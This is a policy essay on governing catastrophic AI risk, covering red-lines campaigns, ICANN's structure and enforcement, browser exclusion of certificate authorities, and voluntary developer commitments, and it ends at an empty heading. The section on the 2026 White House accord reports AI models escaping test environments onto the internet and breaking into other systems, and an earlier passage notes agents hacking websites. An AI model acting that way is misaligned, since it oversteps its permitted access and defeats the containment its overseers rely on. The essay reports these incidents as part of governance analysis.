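The signatories included Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio and Andrew Yao, all winners of the Turing Award, computing's highest prize, according to FAR.AI's page on the *International Dialogues on AI Safety*. They signed as individuals, so their signatures do not commit any government or company. Beyond red lines, they also asked for registration of large training runs and for at least a third of AI research budgets to go to safety. IDAIS's *Consensus Statement on AI Safety as a Global Public Good*, from a later meeting in Venice,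 proposes requiring developers to show authorities in their own countries that their systems will not cross the red lines.

The wording still leaves a lot open to dispute. OpenAI's agents hacked into websites in 2026, but whether they had crossed the fourth line would have depended on how much damage counts as serious, and nobody was responsible for deciding that.

Rivals reached the Singapore Consensus by leaving policy out altogether. In April 2025, more than a hundred people from 11 countries met in Singapore to discuss priorities for technical safety research. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (Tegmark, Mindermann and colleagues, 2025) lists contributors from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Tsinghua University and the Chinese Academy of Sciences. It also lists staff from government institutes in Britain, Japan and South Korea, but nobody from the US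 federal government. All contributed in a personal capacity. Funders may find the resulting research agenda useful, but no one is obliged to follow it.

The *Global Call for AI Red Lines* urges governments to agree on red lines for AI, with robust enforcement, by the end of 2026. The French Center for AI Safety, The Future Society and a research centre at Berkeley launched it at the UN on 22 September 2025, with support from more than 200 prominent people and 70 organisations (Global Call for AI Red Lines, *Former Heads of State, Nobel Laureates, and Thought Leaders Urge International Agreement*, 2025). More than 300 individuals have now signed, including Nobel laureates, former presidents and employees of leading AI companies, but no government has. The organisers define a red line as a prohibition on a use or behaviour of AI that is too dangerous to permit under any circumstances, but the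 call does not specify any red lines.

The organisers' official explanation for not naming any red lines is that scientists and diplomats should define them together. One organiser told critics more frankly that naming a particular line would probably have killed the project, and that the core team was unsure about the wording because some versions might have done more harm than good. By the logic of the table of clauses, each named line would have reduced the number of signatures. The critics replied that a call for red lines that names none is hard to distinguish from a call for good regulation, and that the signatories may have endorsed quite different things.

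The organisers do offer examples of red lines in the FAQ on their website. Some are fairly concrete, such as a ban on the uncontrolled release of AI agents that find and exploit unknown software flaws faster than defenders can patch them. Others would prohibit things that are already common, such as AI systems that pass for human.

The deadline is now less than a month away, and governments are nowhere near meeting it. The organisers had hoped that states would endorse some first red lines at the Delhi summit in February 2026, that a UN dialogue in July would produce a list, and that the General Assembly or a group of ministers would open the way to treaty negotiations by December. The dialogue took place in Geneva on 6 and 7 July, according to Brookings' *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide*. Even if everything had gone to plan, negotiations would only have been starting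 at the end of the year, when the call had demanded that an agreement already be in operation.

The organisers report six workshops in five countries and contacts with diplomats from more than twenty. They also count US Vice President JD Vance among the leaders who support binding international guardrails, which is hard to reconcile with Trump's speeches. The closest governments have come is the Finnish and Norwegian call, whose signatories want states to meet when AI systems cross certain thresholds but don't define the thresholds.

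### A narrow aim with a lot of machinery

The Global Compact on Extreme AI Risks is a proposal with no signatories. The Strategic Foresight Group, a think tank in Mumbai, launched it in Geneva in July 2026. ICT4Peace, a foundation that co-hosted the launch, reported that the heads of several humanitarian and civil society organisations and representatives of some African governments supported it.

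The Strategic Foresight Group's *The Essential Convergence* (2026) proposes leaving most AI regulation to individual countries and dealing internationally with only the most severe risks. Founding Fuel's *Why AI Needs a New Safety Architecture* (2026) describes how this would work. An accord would define AI systems as unacceptable if they enable weapons of mass destruction or could lead to an irreversible loss of human control. Common standards for frontier risks, an exchange for incident reports and an international insurance facility would support the accord. A "two-key" system would allow the release of the most dangerous scientific models only if both the developer and an independent body approved.

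Almost every government could accept the accord, but the two-key system would be harder to accept. In June 2026 Trump signed an executive order for a voluntary scheme under which developers give the government up to 30 days of access to a model before release. The order rejects mandatory licensing, according to the Geneva Centre for Security Policy's *The U.S. And China Agree On Almost Nothing Except AI's Deadliest Risks* (2026). A rule requiring an independent body to approve a release closely resembles licensing. An agreement can therefore lose members over its methods even when they all share its aim, and Bayer's registry would face the same difficulty.

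The compact's supporters can reply that governments are converging anyway. South Korean and Chinese rules both single out models trained with roughly 10²⁶ or more computing operations, and a draft bill in the US Congress would set a comparable threshold. This is evidence that officials in very different systems worry about similar models. But these governments haven't promised each other to keep such rules, so any of them could change its own without breaking a commitment.

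### Safety research that rivals could share

Rivals can cooperate on safety technology even when they agree on little else. In the early 1960s the United States shared with the Soviet Union the basic designs of devices that prevent unauthorised detonation of nuclear weapons. It did so because an accidental Soviet explosion would have been bad for Americans too, and because the early devices were simple enough to explain without giving away weapon secrets. Tegmark and colleagues similarly point to Boeing and Airbus, which compete for orders but share safety information.

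Bucknall and colleagues asked which areas of AI safety research would be least risky for geopolitical rivals to work on together. Joint work might advance dangerous capabilities in general or help the rival more than oneself. It might also expose secrets, or give the rival a chance to sabotage something. The study concluded that two areas were easier than the rest:

- **Verification methods**, which check a claim about an AI system, such as how much computing power its developer used to train it. They mostly confirm what the owner already knows. A rival could hide a flaw in a method in order to cheat later, but the partners could reduce that risk by publishing the designs and paying outsiders to find flaws.
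- **Shared protocols**, such as a common definition of an AI incident. They write down what everyone already knows, so they give little away.

Shared infrastructure and joint testing were harder. Computing power provided for safety research can also serve harmful purposes, and tests of whether a model can help with biological or nuclear weapons may draw on secret knowledge. This complicates a minimal consensus on preventing catastrophe, because the dangers governments most readily agree to prevent are among the hardest for them to test for together.

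The study compared the risks of cooperation but did not try to measure the benefits, so the safest topics may not be the most useful ones. Chinese and American engineers could also build an excellent verification tool together, such as a meter for computing power, and both governments could still refuse to install it. Chatham House argues that China cannot accept verification that gives outsiders access to confidential model weights and training processes.

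### The lowest common denominator

The organisers of the red-lines call consider it an advantage that red lines are the "lowest common denominator" on which states can agree. Chatham House uses the same phrase as a warning, because UN negotiators who need everyone's consent tend to weaken a text until it requires very little of states.

The organisers' own list of precedents supports the warning. It includes a 2021 recommendation in which all 193 members of UNESCO, the UN's cultural and scientific agency, called for a ban on using AI for social scoring and mass surveillance. Those governments probably haven't all given up mass surveillance. Many governments may sign a commitment because they agree with it, or because they expect nobody to check whether they comply.

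A more philosophical objection is that catastrophe is not a neutral category. Even governments that share Bayer's premise, that human life is worth preserving, can disagree about how much to give up to protect it. A government might think a year's delay would cut the chance of an AI disaster from 1% to 0.5%, but raise the chance of losing a decisive military lead to its rival from 10% to 20%. Two governments that both want humanity to survive could accept these numbers and still choose differently, because they disagree about how bad defeat would be compared with disaster.

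Governments may also disagree about what belongs on the list. The Strategic Foresight Group counts large-scale manipulation among its four extreme risks, but governments that censor the press will define manipulation differently from those that don't. Limiting the list to mass death and loss of control avoids that argument, which seems a good reason to keep it short, but it doesn't resolve the disagreement over how much risk to accept.

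Vague wording lets governments sign an agreement now and argue about its meaning later. That can be sensible when the science is changing quickly, since a technical body can set the thresholds and revise them. The drawback is that governments that put off defining "human control" will probably have to define it when a particular company has a particular model to defend.

### Can a minimum grow?

Supporters of minimal agreements reply that the first text is only a beginning. The Geneva Centre for Security Policy's article argues that international rules on civil aviation, nuclear safety and disease surveillance all began with narrow, practical steps to reduce risk. Ozone protection is an even clearer example. A 1985 convention required no specific cuts in the chemicals that were destroying the ozone layer, but the Montreal Protocol added cuts two years later, and governments then tightened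 them repeatedly. Both agreements were treaties, however, so they don't show that non-binding commitments can grow in the same way.

The best AI example is the understanding between the United States and China. ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety channel* (2026) reports that the two governments agreed in September 2026 to set up a channel for handling AI-related incidents. In November, after Trump met Xi in Shenzhen, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent announced that the two leaders had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). In two years the subject had grown from nuclear weapons to military decisions in general, even though Trump rejects global AI rules.

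This is encouraging, but the promise may have weakened as it broadened. In 2024 the presidents spoke of human control, whereas Bessent spoke of human involvement, and a soldier who approves every target a machine suggests could be involved without having much control. The scope is also uncertain. *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (Udinmwen, 2026) describes an understanding about major military action and notes that neither side has explained how it will work.

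The Singapore Consensus has also grown. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (Casper and Mindermann, 2026) is a second edition with contributors from 13 countries. It has a new section on helping society withstand AI failures and a companion report with ten principles for managing AI agents, including the ability to interrupt them. The consensus could expand without losing members partly because it is still non-binding, and its contributors describe it as "not a policy document".

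The AI summits went less smoothly when they broadened their subject. In Paris in February 2025, 58 countries endorsed a statement on inclusive AI, about twice as many as had signed at Bletchley, but the United States and Britain refused. The new American administration might have rejected a narrow text as well, so the statement's breadth was probably not the only cause. For managing catastrophic risk, losing the United States, which has the most frontier developers, mattered more than gaining some thirty signatories.

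## Multistakeholder bodies: how they decide and enforce by contract

A short agreement leaves most of the rules unwritten, and Bayer would have a multistakeholder body write them. Like others, she looks to ICANN, which coordinates the internet's domain names. *International AI Institutions* cites a scholar who proposes ICANN as a model for governing AI, and a group of scholars who list it among the more successful examples of governance without binding law. ICANN was founded in 1998 and enforces its rules against companies in many countries, so it has a long record to examine.

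### How ICANN takes decisions

ICANN is a non-profit corporation in California with 16 voting directors. Under ICANN's *Bylaws for Internet Corporation for Assigned Names and Numbers* (2022), a nominating committee fills eight of the seats. Three "supporting organisations" fill two each. They represent, respectively, the bodies that hand out numerical internet addresses, the managers of country domains such as .de, and people with a stake in generic domains such as .com. Individual internet users get one seat through a network of user groups called At-Large, and ICANN's president has the last. Directors must vote for what they think is best for ICANN, even if the group that nominated them wants something else.

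The generic-domain organisation's council develops most of the policy on generic domains and votes in two houses. One house has seven votes, six of them held by registries and registrars, the companies that run domains and sell names under contract with ICANN. The other has 13 votes, held by business users, non-commercial users and one appointee. To recommend a new obligation on the contracted companies, the council normally needs either two-thirds of each house, or three-quarters of one and a majority of the other. Either threshold requires at least four of the seven votes in the companies' house, so at least three of the six company representatives have to agree.

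Governments have only an advisory role in ICANN. No government official can be a director, but any national government can join the Governmental Advisory Committee. The board must consider the committee's advice and explain why if it does not follow it. If no government formally objects to the advice, the board needs a 60% vote to reject it. That is ten of the 16 directors, only one more than a majority of the full board.

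Governments can still delay an ICANN decision for years through advice, even without a veto. The retailer Amazon applied for the domain .amazon in 2012, and Brazil and Peru objected because their region shares the name. The governments' advisory committee advised against the application in 2013, and ICANN's board rejected it in 2014. Amazon appealed, and in 2017 an independent panel found that the board had deferred to the governments without judging for itself whether their reasons were good. ICANN approved the application in 2019.

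### What replaced American oversight

Until 2016 the US Department of Commerce supervised part of ICANN's work through a contract, and it could in principle have given that work to someone else. When the contract ended, ICANN needed another check on its board, so it created the Empowered Community, a separate association of five groups: the three supporting organisations, the At-Large Advisory Committee and the governments' committee. Together they can remove directors, reject budgets and bylaw changes, and take ICANN to court. Changes to the most important bylaws need their approval, which requires at least three of the five groups to support the change and no more than one to object (ICANN, 2026).

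Overturning an action the board has already taken is harder. According to BTW Media's *The Empowered Community that is not a member*, one group must accept a petition and a second must back it within days. After a public forum, three or four of the five groups, depending on the subject, must vote to reject the action.

In 2026 ALAC petitioned to reject a bylaw change the board had approved, which would let ICANN go on postponing reviews of its own accountability. In its *Empowered Community Rejection Action Petition Notice* (2026), ALAC calculated that the next accountability review might not report until September 2029, nine years after the last. It also accused ICANN of putting the income from new domains first. No other group backed the petition, and it lapsed on 9 June without a vote. The address organisation, ASO, had asked its regional communities for their views, and its *Follow up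 notice to the RIR community* (2026) recorded no input in support. A similar petition had failed in 2025, when the country-domain group shared ALAC's concern about the delays but wanted to rethink the whole system of reviews first.

The trade news site Domain Incite wrote in *Community revolts over ICANN's auction proceeds power grab* that the Empowered Community's only real functions since 2016 had been to approve board appointments and "rubber-stamp the budget". BTW Media points out that counting only successful challenges misses whatever the board didn't dare to do. Both could be right. The threat of dismissal probably deters outrageous decisions, but it is less likely to prevent another year's delay to a review, because few groups will think that worth a fight.

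### Rough consensus at the Internet Engineering Task Force

The Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which writes many of the technical standards that let different networks work together, tries to avoid voting. It has participants but no members, so nobody could say who was entitled to vote. Its working groups instead look for "rough consensus", which Resnick (2014) explains in *On Consensus and Humming in the IETF*.

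Suppose a group has to choose between two data formats, A and B. If the chair asks whether everyone is happy with A, several people will object. Even more will object to B, and the group will seem stuck. Resnick advises the chair to ask who could not live with A, and why. The group then works through the reasons and changes the design if an objection is sound. If the group has properly considered an objection and decided it isn't serious enough to stop the work, the chair can declare rough consensus over the objector's protests, and the objector can appeal. Chairs sometimes ask people to hum for or against a proposal, partly to make clear that nobody is counting votes.

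On this view, a hundred supporters and five objectors may not amount to rough consensus if nobody has answered the five objectors' concerns. This makes the process harder for a company to control, because it gains little by filling the room with its employees. Votes can be swayed more easily that way. In 1980, American makers of steel conduit, the tubing that protects electrical wires, feared that the National Fire Protection Association would approve plastic conduit in its widely used safety code. They recruited 230 people to join the association and vote, and the plastic lost by 394 to 390. A plastic manufacturer sued one of the steel companies and won, and the Supreme Court upheld the verdict in 1988.

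An AI body could use rough consensus to choose test methods or a format for incident reports, because engineers can often show whether an objection to these is right. Rough consensus would be much less useful for deciding how much risk to accept, which engineering can't settle. Resnick also rules out horse-trading, in which two people drop their objections to each other's proposals so that both go into the standard. Diplomats constantly make such trades, and an agreement between rival governments may well depend on them.

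### The chain of contracts

IETF standards are voluntary, but ICANN can impose obligations through contracts. It signs one with each generic registry, the company that keeps the master list of names in a domain, as Verisign does for .com. It signs another with each registrar, a company that sells names to the public, such as GoDaddy. Registrars pass many of ICANN's conditions on to their customers.

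Suppose a fraudster registers a domain name and uses it to impersonate a bank. ICANN has no contract with the fraudster, but its contract with the registrar requires the registrar to investigate complaints and act against the name. If the registrar does nothing, ICANN can send it a notice of breach and eventually withdraw the registrar's accreditation, ending its right to sell names in generic domains.

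The Estonian registrar Trustname lost its accreditation this way in 2026. According to CircleID, ICANN sent it four breach notices in 78 days, then terminated its contract on 27 August, effective 11 September. Criminals had used some of its domains in phishing campaigns that impersonated financial institutions, as CADE reported in *ICANN terminates two registrars over compliance and DNS abuse failures* (2026). Trustname had admitted shortcomings and been making changes since February, but ICANN did not think the changes were good enough.

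Simpler breaches take less time. On 6 May 2026, ICANN gave the registrar DOMUS 21 days to pay overdue fees in a *Notice of Breach of Registrar Accreditation Agreement* (2026). DOMUS missed the deadline, and two days later ICANN sent a *Notice of Termination of Registrar Accreditation Agreement* (2026), terminating the agreement from 14 June, 39 days after the breach notice.

ICANN usually moves a terminated registrar's customers to another registrar, so the penalty falls mainly on the company that broke the rules. Customers still face some risk, and Murphy (2025), in *gTLD loses its second-largest registrar after breach*, reported that terminating a registrar in Dubai had endangered about 10,000 domain names.

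These cases are good evidence for part of Bayer's argument. ICANN, an American non-profit, forced companies in Estonia and Dubai out of a line of business without any parliament having to ratify anything. But it took one to three months to act on breaches that were fairly easy to prove, which would be far too slow if a developer had just released a model that could attack power stations. Contracts can allow immediate suspension, but an AI body would need to negotiate that power before the emergency.

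### Ukraine's request to remove Russian domains

On 28 February 2022, four days after Russia began its full-scale invasion, Ukraine's deputy prime minister asked ICANN for sanctions on Russia's access to the internet. His letter (Fedorov, 2022) asked ICANN to revoke .ru and Russia's other country domains, help cancel the security certificates of websites in those domains, and shut down certain servers in Moscow and St Petersburg that help computers look up domain names.

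ICANN's chief executive, Göran Marby, refused two days later, in a reply reprinted in full in Zournas (2022), *Ukraine asks ICANN for sanctions targeting Russia. ICANN refuses!* Marby wrote that independent operators ran the servers and other companies issued the certificates. For country domains, ICANN mostly checks requests from the country itself, and no agreed policy allowed it to disconnect a domain on its own initiative. Marby added that ICANN "has been built to ensure that the Internet works" and had no authority to impose sanctions.

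ICANN coordinates the master list of top-level domains, so the obstacle to removing Russia's domain, .ru, at Ukraine's request was mainly policy rather than engineering. If ICANN had agreed, every government with an enemy would have had reason to worry about its own domain, and some might have set up a separate naming system.

Private companies were quicker to take sides. Murphy (2022), *ICANN bigwigs support sanctions on Russian domains*, reports that the registrars GoDaddy, Namecheap, IONOS and 101domain had already announced what amounted to commercial sanctions on Russia. Current and former ICANN directors were among 36 technology policy experts who called for a new list of sanctioned domains that networks could block, so they supported sanctions as long as ICANN didn't impose them.

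ICANN regularly terminates registrars, so its refusal doesn't mean that a neutral body can never exclude anyone. It can terminate them and stay neutral because they all sign much the same contract and know in advance what they can lose their accreditation for. Bayer's narrow mandate would help an AI body in the same way. The body would be in trouble if a government asked it to cut off a rival's developers because of a war. It would be in even more trouble if the rival's military had really built a dangerous model, because outsiders couldn't then tell the safety case from the political one.

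### How browsers exclude certificate authorities

Ukraine had sent its request about certificates to the wrong organisation. A certificate is a small file that lets a browser check that it has reached the real website. A bank, for example, gets one from a certificate authority, a company that checks that the bank controls its domain name and then signs the certificate. When a customer visits, the browser checks that the signature leads back to an authority on its trusted list. If it doesn't, the browser shows a full-page security warning, and many visitors leave. Apple, Google, Microsoft and Mozilla (the maker of Firefox) control the most important lists. If all four drop an authority, public websites have almost no reason to buy its certificates.

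In the summer of 2011 an intruder broke into the Dutch certificate authority DigiNotar and issued more than 500 false certificates, including one for Google. Someone then used the Google certificate to intercept the traffic of internet users, nearly all of them in Iran. DigiNotar discovered the break-in in July but did not warn the public. On 28 August an Iranian user asked on a Google forum about a strange warning in Chrome, and within about two days Google, Microsoft and Mozilla had moved to stop trusting DigiNotar's certificates. The company was bankrupt by 20 September. The Dutch government used DigiNotar for its own websites, so Microsoft agreed to delay an update in the Netherlands for several days while officials found replacements.

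Symantec was too big for this treatment, since it had issued about 30% of the web's valid certificates in 2015. In January 2017 an independent researcher, Andrew Ayer, found certificates that Symantec should not have issued. Google investigated further and concluded in March that it could not rely on the checks behind at least 30,000 certificates. Symantec called this exaggerated and admitted to problems with only 127. After months of argument, Google announced that Chrome would reject Symantec's older certificates in stages, the last of which came in October 2018. By then Symantec had sold its certificate business to a competitor, DigiCert, for $950 million and a stake in DigiCert. Even then, Mozilla postponed its final step because more than 1% of the top million websites had still not replaced their Symantec certificates.

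Entrust lost browsers' trust after a series of smaller failures. In 2024 it turned out to have issued more than 26,000 certificates containing an error, and it was reluctant to cancel them as quickly as the industry's rules required. Few of these certificates put anyone in danger. But Entrust had been promising Google improvements for years, and in June 2024 Google announced that Chrome would stop trusting new Entrust certificates that November. Mozilla followed a month later. Existing certificates kept working until they expired, so customers did not have to rush to replace them. Entrust sold its public certificate business to Sectigo in early 2025.

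This is probably the best evidence that exclusion can work without a treaty, but it is weaker evidence for multistakeholder bodies. Certificate authorities and browser makers write common rules in the CA/Browser Forum, but each browser maker decides alone which authorities to trust. Google didn't need anyone else's vote to drop Entrust.

### What made exclusion work, and how AI compares

Four companies could exclude a certificate authority from most of the web, so few people had to agree. Control over AI computing power is similarly concentrated, because only a few companies make the best chips or rent them out at the scale frontier models need. But the largest cloud companies, Microsoft, Google and Amazon, also build AI models or own shares in developers, so they might be too lenient with a partner or too hard on a competitor. Google has a milder conflict of interest over certificates, because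 it runs its own certificate authority.

The resource must also be one that everybody needs. A bank can't do business online if browsers warn its customers away, and developers need chips just as badly to train a frontier model. The weakness in Bayer's registry is that developers don't need an API that someone else has approved. People who have downloaded an open-weight model need even less.

Breaches of the certificate rules are unusually easy to see. Chrome and other browsers require authorities to record new certificates in public logs, and Ayer found the Symantec certificates by searching these logs. AI has no equivalent, and easily seen breaches are the condition it meets least well. A developer that skips a safety test leaves no public trace, and one that loses control of a model inside its own data centre may be the only party that knows.

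Certificates were also cheap and easy to replace. A website that loses one can get another from a competing authority, sometimes free, without its visitors noticing. A hospital that has built its software around one AI model can't switch as easily. The Symantec case suggests that gatekeepers will be patient with a company that many people depend on, even when a substitute is available, and the leading AI developers have many more users than DigiNotar did.

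A state that expects exclusion can also build its own system. When Western certificate authorities stopped serving some Russian websites in 2022, Russia began issuing state certificates, which the Russian browser Yandex accepted and the main Western browsers did not. This affected few people outside Russia, but a country that responded to exclusion by building its own frontier models without outside oversight would endanger everyone else.

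### Who turns up, and who pays

Powerful states and companies have reason to try to capture a body that can ruin a company. Bayer worries about this, and also that smaller countries and civil society groups will never get a real say. ICANN's bylaws list avoiding capture among its core values, but it still gives the companies it regulates a great deal of power. If an AI body used ICANN's voting rules, six leading AI developers could block any new safety obligation if four of them opposed it.

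Formal votes matter less if only some people can afford to take part. The Centre for Internet and Society, an Indian research group, found that the most active contributors to the mailing lists that shaped the 2016 reforms were mostly men, from Western countries, and from industry or technical organisations. ICANN can pay for volunteers on its generic-names council to travel to meetings but is not obliged to. Routine agendas also discourage participation. At the Seville forum in June 2026, two participants commented on the proposed bylaw changes and nobody submitted a written question. The changes were minor, so most people probably had little reason to take part, but a company whose profits depend on the rules can pay someone to attend every such meeting.

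Besides the rotating seats and appeals in her design, Bayer wants open nominations to working groups and public comment on important decisions. These safeguards are sensible, and ICANN already has versions of most of them. They let critics be heard but don't guarantee them other groups' support. ALAC used two of these procedures. It sent detailed objections during the public comment period on the postponed reviews, but by its own account few, if any, of its recommendations made it into the final text. It then filed its petition, which the other groups let lapse.

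Her limit on the government veto may have more effect. A government could keep a rule out of the charter, but it couldn't protect a national champion that later broke a rule the charter did include. This gives governments a strong reason to veto rules at the start, however, because they can't shield their champions later.

### The law of the place where the body sits

Even a private global body has to be incorporated somewhere, which gives that place's courts and officials some power over it. In 2019 a private equity firm agreed to pay more than $1.1 billion for the registry that runs .org, the domain many charities use. California's attorney general, who supervises non-profits in the state, including ICANN, urged ICANN in April 2020 to block the sale, and it did so two weeks later. Many charities were delighted, but they might have objected to the attorney general's intervention if he had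 supported the sale.

American courts have been more careful. Victims of terrorism who had won judgments against Iran tried to collect by seizing its country domain, .ir. An appeals court refused to allow this in 2016, largely because of the harm to other people who used the domain. ICANN must also obey American sanctions, and may need a licence to deal with people in some countries. The problem would be worse for an AI body in California, since Chinese developers would be asking an organisation under American jurisdiction for permission to operate. A European founder, which Bayer prefers, would reduce this problem, although the EU has sanctions of its own.

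Companies that cooperate on safety also have to obey competition law. The US Sherman Act prohibits agreements that unreasonably restrain trade, and EU law has a similar rule. AI developers can usually agree on how to run a test. A promise to hold back every new model for three months would be riskier because it limits what customers can buy, and a safety motive may not make it lawful. An American engineers' society once banned its members from competing on price, arguing that cheap engineering was dangerous, and the Supreme Court rejected that defence in 1978. EU law leaves more room for agreements with wider public benefits. In 1999 the European Commission allowed washing-machine makers to agree to stop producing their least efficient machines, partly because of the benefit to the environment.

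If cloud companies jointly promised to refuse every developer on a public list of offenders, an excluded developer could sue them for organising a boycott. Browser makers avoid much of this risk by deciding separately, and cloud companies could do the same while using the same list. A legislature could exempt joint safety agreements, but the arrangement would then need a vote in at least one parliament.

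### Countries without AI companies

Most countries have no frontier developer, large cloud company or browser maker. They can suffer from a dangerous model as much as anyone, but they have little to withhold from its developer. Whether they have a say therefore depends heavily on the voting rules.

*The Forum on AI Risk and Resilience (FAIRR)*, by the Special Competitive Studies Project (SCSP), an American think tank, proposes a body under the G20, with no treaty, that would agree on standards for national regulators to apply. Companies above a threshold of computing power would be full voting members. States together would have twice as many votes as companies, to keep governments in charge. Each state would have at least one vote, with the number depending on how many qualifying companies it had. Academics and civil society would only advise. States would pay most of the budget, because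 the SCSP thinks private money would make the forum look captured.

The table applies these rules to an invented forum of 19 countries and 15 companies.

| | Government votes | Company votes | Share of the total |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States (8 companies) | 8 | 8 | 36% |
| China (5 companies) | 5 | 5 | 22% |
| Two countries with 1 company each | 2 | 2 | 9% |
| Fifteen countries with none | 15 | 0 | 33% |

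Governments have 30 of the 45 votes, as the SCSP intends. But the formula counts American companies twice, once in their own votes and once in their government's. If a decision needed two-thirds, or 30 votes, the American government and American companies could block it with their combined 16, while the fifteen countries without AI companies could not block it even if they all voted together.

The SCSP's reason is that it wants every country with advanced AI inside the forum, so that none builds a rival, and powerful countries tend to stay in bodies that reflect their power. Bayer wants equal representation for the different kinds of members, which is fairer to small countries but gives the United States less reason to join. Neither design can fully satisfy both small and powerful countries, and a body to prevent catastrophe can probably do without a small country more easily than without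 the United States.

Konstantinos Komaitis, who writes on internet policy, would prefer a network of AI safety and evaluation institutes to a central body. In *AI Governance Needs an Internet-Style Network, Not a Global Overseer*, Komaitis (2026) responds to the Finnish and Norwegian call for a possible new institution by pointing out that nobody runs the internet. The IETF writes standards, ICANN coordinates names, regional registries hand out addresses, and security teams around the world exchange warnings. The AI institutes would similarly work as a network, with common methods, accreditation and controlled access to models. Countries could then develop expertise in what concerns them. For example, a researcher in Nairobi might notice a danger in a local language that an evaluator in Silicon Valley would miss.

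The proposal addresses a kind of capture that voting rules can't fix, in which governments struggle to regulate AI companies because they depend on those companies for evidence. Komaitis cares more about making sure no one controls the knowledge than about giving everyone an equal seat. A network is also harder to capture, because a company would have to win over many institutes rather than one board.

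But an institute in Nairobi that found a dangerous model could not stop anyone from using it. It would also need the developer's permission to examine the model properly, unless a government or customer could insist on access. Ayer had no power over Symantec in 2017 either, but the public logs let him find the bad certificates without asking Symantec, and Google could act on what he found. A network of AI institutes would need similar access to evidence and someone who could act on its findings. The developers themselves and the cloud companies that host them are best placed to provide both.

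## Voluntary commitments by companies and governments

AI developers hold most of the evidence about their own models, and no international body can make them share it or act on it. Governments have mostly responded by asking developers for voluntary commitments to act responsibly. Companies have signed several such commitments since 2023, sometimes alongside governments, and researchers have begun to check whether companies keep them.

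### How a promise is meant to change behaviour

A voluntary commitment is a company's public promise to do something the law does not require. For the promise to change the company's behaviour, outsiders must be able to check whether the company kept it, and the company must lose something if it didn't. It might lose customers, or employees who joined because of the promise. Politicians who had held off regulating might also decide to regulate.

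Suppose a developer has promised to protect its model's parameters from theft. Keeping the promise would cost $20 million, and the developer would lose $100 million in business if it were caught breaking it. A developer that cared only about money would keep the promise if the chance of being caught was above 20%. But security work happens inside the company, so the chance might be closer to 2%, and the developer would then keep the promise only if it stood to lose more than $1 billion. A promise to publish a safety report with each new model is much easier to check, since anyone can see whether the report has been published.

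Vague wording protects a company as secrecy does, because nobody can show that it broke a promise to do whatever is "appropriate". Companies rarely decide whether to keep a promise based only on the risk of being caught. Some keep promises because the people in charge believe in them, and employees can cite a published promise when arguing with an impatient manager. Still, the risk of being caught is a reasonable guide to which promises are likely to fail.

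### The promises of 2023 and 2024

In July 2023 seven American companies, including OpenAI, Google, Meta and Anthropic, made eight commitments at the Biden White House. They promised to test their models for dangers before release, share information about risks, protect unreleased model weights (the trained parameters), and report publicly on what their models could and could not do. Other commitments covered labelling AI-generated content and research on social harms. Nine more companies had signed by July 2024. Most of the promises applied only to models more powerful than the best of mid-2023, and the companies intended to keep them until regulation covered the same issues.

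The G7 governments published the Hiroshima code of conduct in October 2023. It lists eleven actions for organisations that develop advanced AI, anywhere in the world, and overlaps heavily with the White House list. At first there was no way to tell who was following it. In February 2025 the OECD, whose members are mostly rich countries, opened a questionnaire in which organisations could describe how they follow the code.

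The Seoul Frontier AI Safety Commitments of May 2024 were much more demanding. Sixteen companies signed at first, including Zhipu from China, Mistral from France and G42 from the United Arab Emirates, and four joined later. Each promised to publish a safety framework before the next AI summit, in February 2025. The framework would set thresholds at which the risk from a model became intolerable, and explain how the company would keep the risk below them. Each company also promised "not to develop or deploy a model or system at all" if it couldn't keep the risk below those thresholds.

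This is the closest that AI companies have come to a shared promise to stop. But each company sets its own thresholds, so two signatories could both keep the promise while accepting very different risks. Most Chinese developers did not sign. Seventeen of them, including DeepSeek and Alibaba, made separate safety commitments through a Chinese industry alliance that December.

### The White House accord of September 2026

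On 29 September 2026, Trump and senior executives of six American companies (Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX's xAI) signed a two-page "Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities". Trump published it as the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. *Six AI Companies Sign White House Accord* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026) explains that "Super Intelligence" is his preferred term for AI in general.

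According to Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, companies that train and deploy frontier models should set up four layers of control:

1. Internal controls monitor what models can do and whether they are aligned, during both training and deployment. They cover cyber, biological and chemical dangers, and should stop models from hacking into other systems.
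2. An internal team checks that the controls are working and that the company fixes any problems.
3. An independent external auditor or evaluator assesses whether the controls are working.
4. An independent committee of the board of directors receives reports from all of these people and makes sure that problems get fixed.

The clause on hacking followed a summer in which three of the companies disclosed the kind of incident they were now promising to prevent. Anthropic reported four cases in which its Claude models got from a test environment onto the internet and entered other organisations' systems without permission. OpenAI and Meta disclosed similar incidents.

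The webindia123 report *Trump-Tech czars sign "morally binding" accord on super intelligence* (2026) describes the accord's four layers as mandatory, but the accord itself uses the word "should". Its firmest language comes near the end, where the signatories declare that "each of our companies are committed to doing this", whether or not a law requires it. This is a real promise to build the four layers.

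The larger weakness is that each company decides what the layers have to achieve. The auditor assesses whether the controls are "operating as intended". If a developer chose to check once a year, with ten questions, whether its model helps people make nerve gas, an auditor could truthfully report that the check was operating as intended. The accord sets no shared limit on risk, so no company has to hold back a model because of an audit result.

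None of the four layers includes publishing the auditor's findings. The signatories expect the audits to give customers and the public confidence, but the reports go to a committee of the company's own board. An independent committee may well be tougher than the chief executive, but it still has a duty to shareholders and can keep an embarrassing report private.

Trump called the accord "morally binding" and "almost like a constitution", according to CBS News' *Trump and major AI executives sign "morally binding" voluntary controls*. But Duball reports in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* that the White House announced no means of enforcing it. Trump praised the companies' "tremendous self-policing" and argued that outsiders would struggle to inspect such complex models. If people misused AI, he expected the Justice Department, the FBI and the CIA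 to catch them. That approach addresses criminal misuse but does little about the risk that a developer loses control of its own model.

In *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution*, a blog post for the libertarian Cato Institute, Londono (2026) welcomed the accord as a step towards self-regulation, though one that left questions open. Meta's Mark Zuckerberg called it a start. Alex Pascal of Harvard's Berkman Klein Center told NPR that only legal liability, regulation and an end to the race between developers would reduce the risks.

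### From pledges to deadlines

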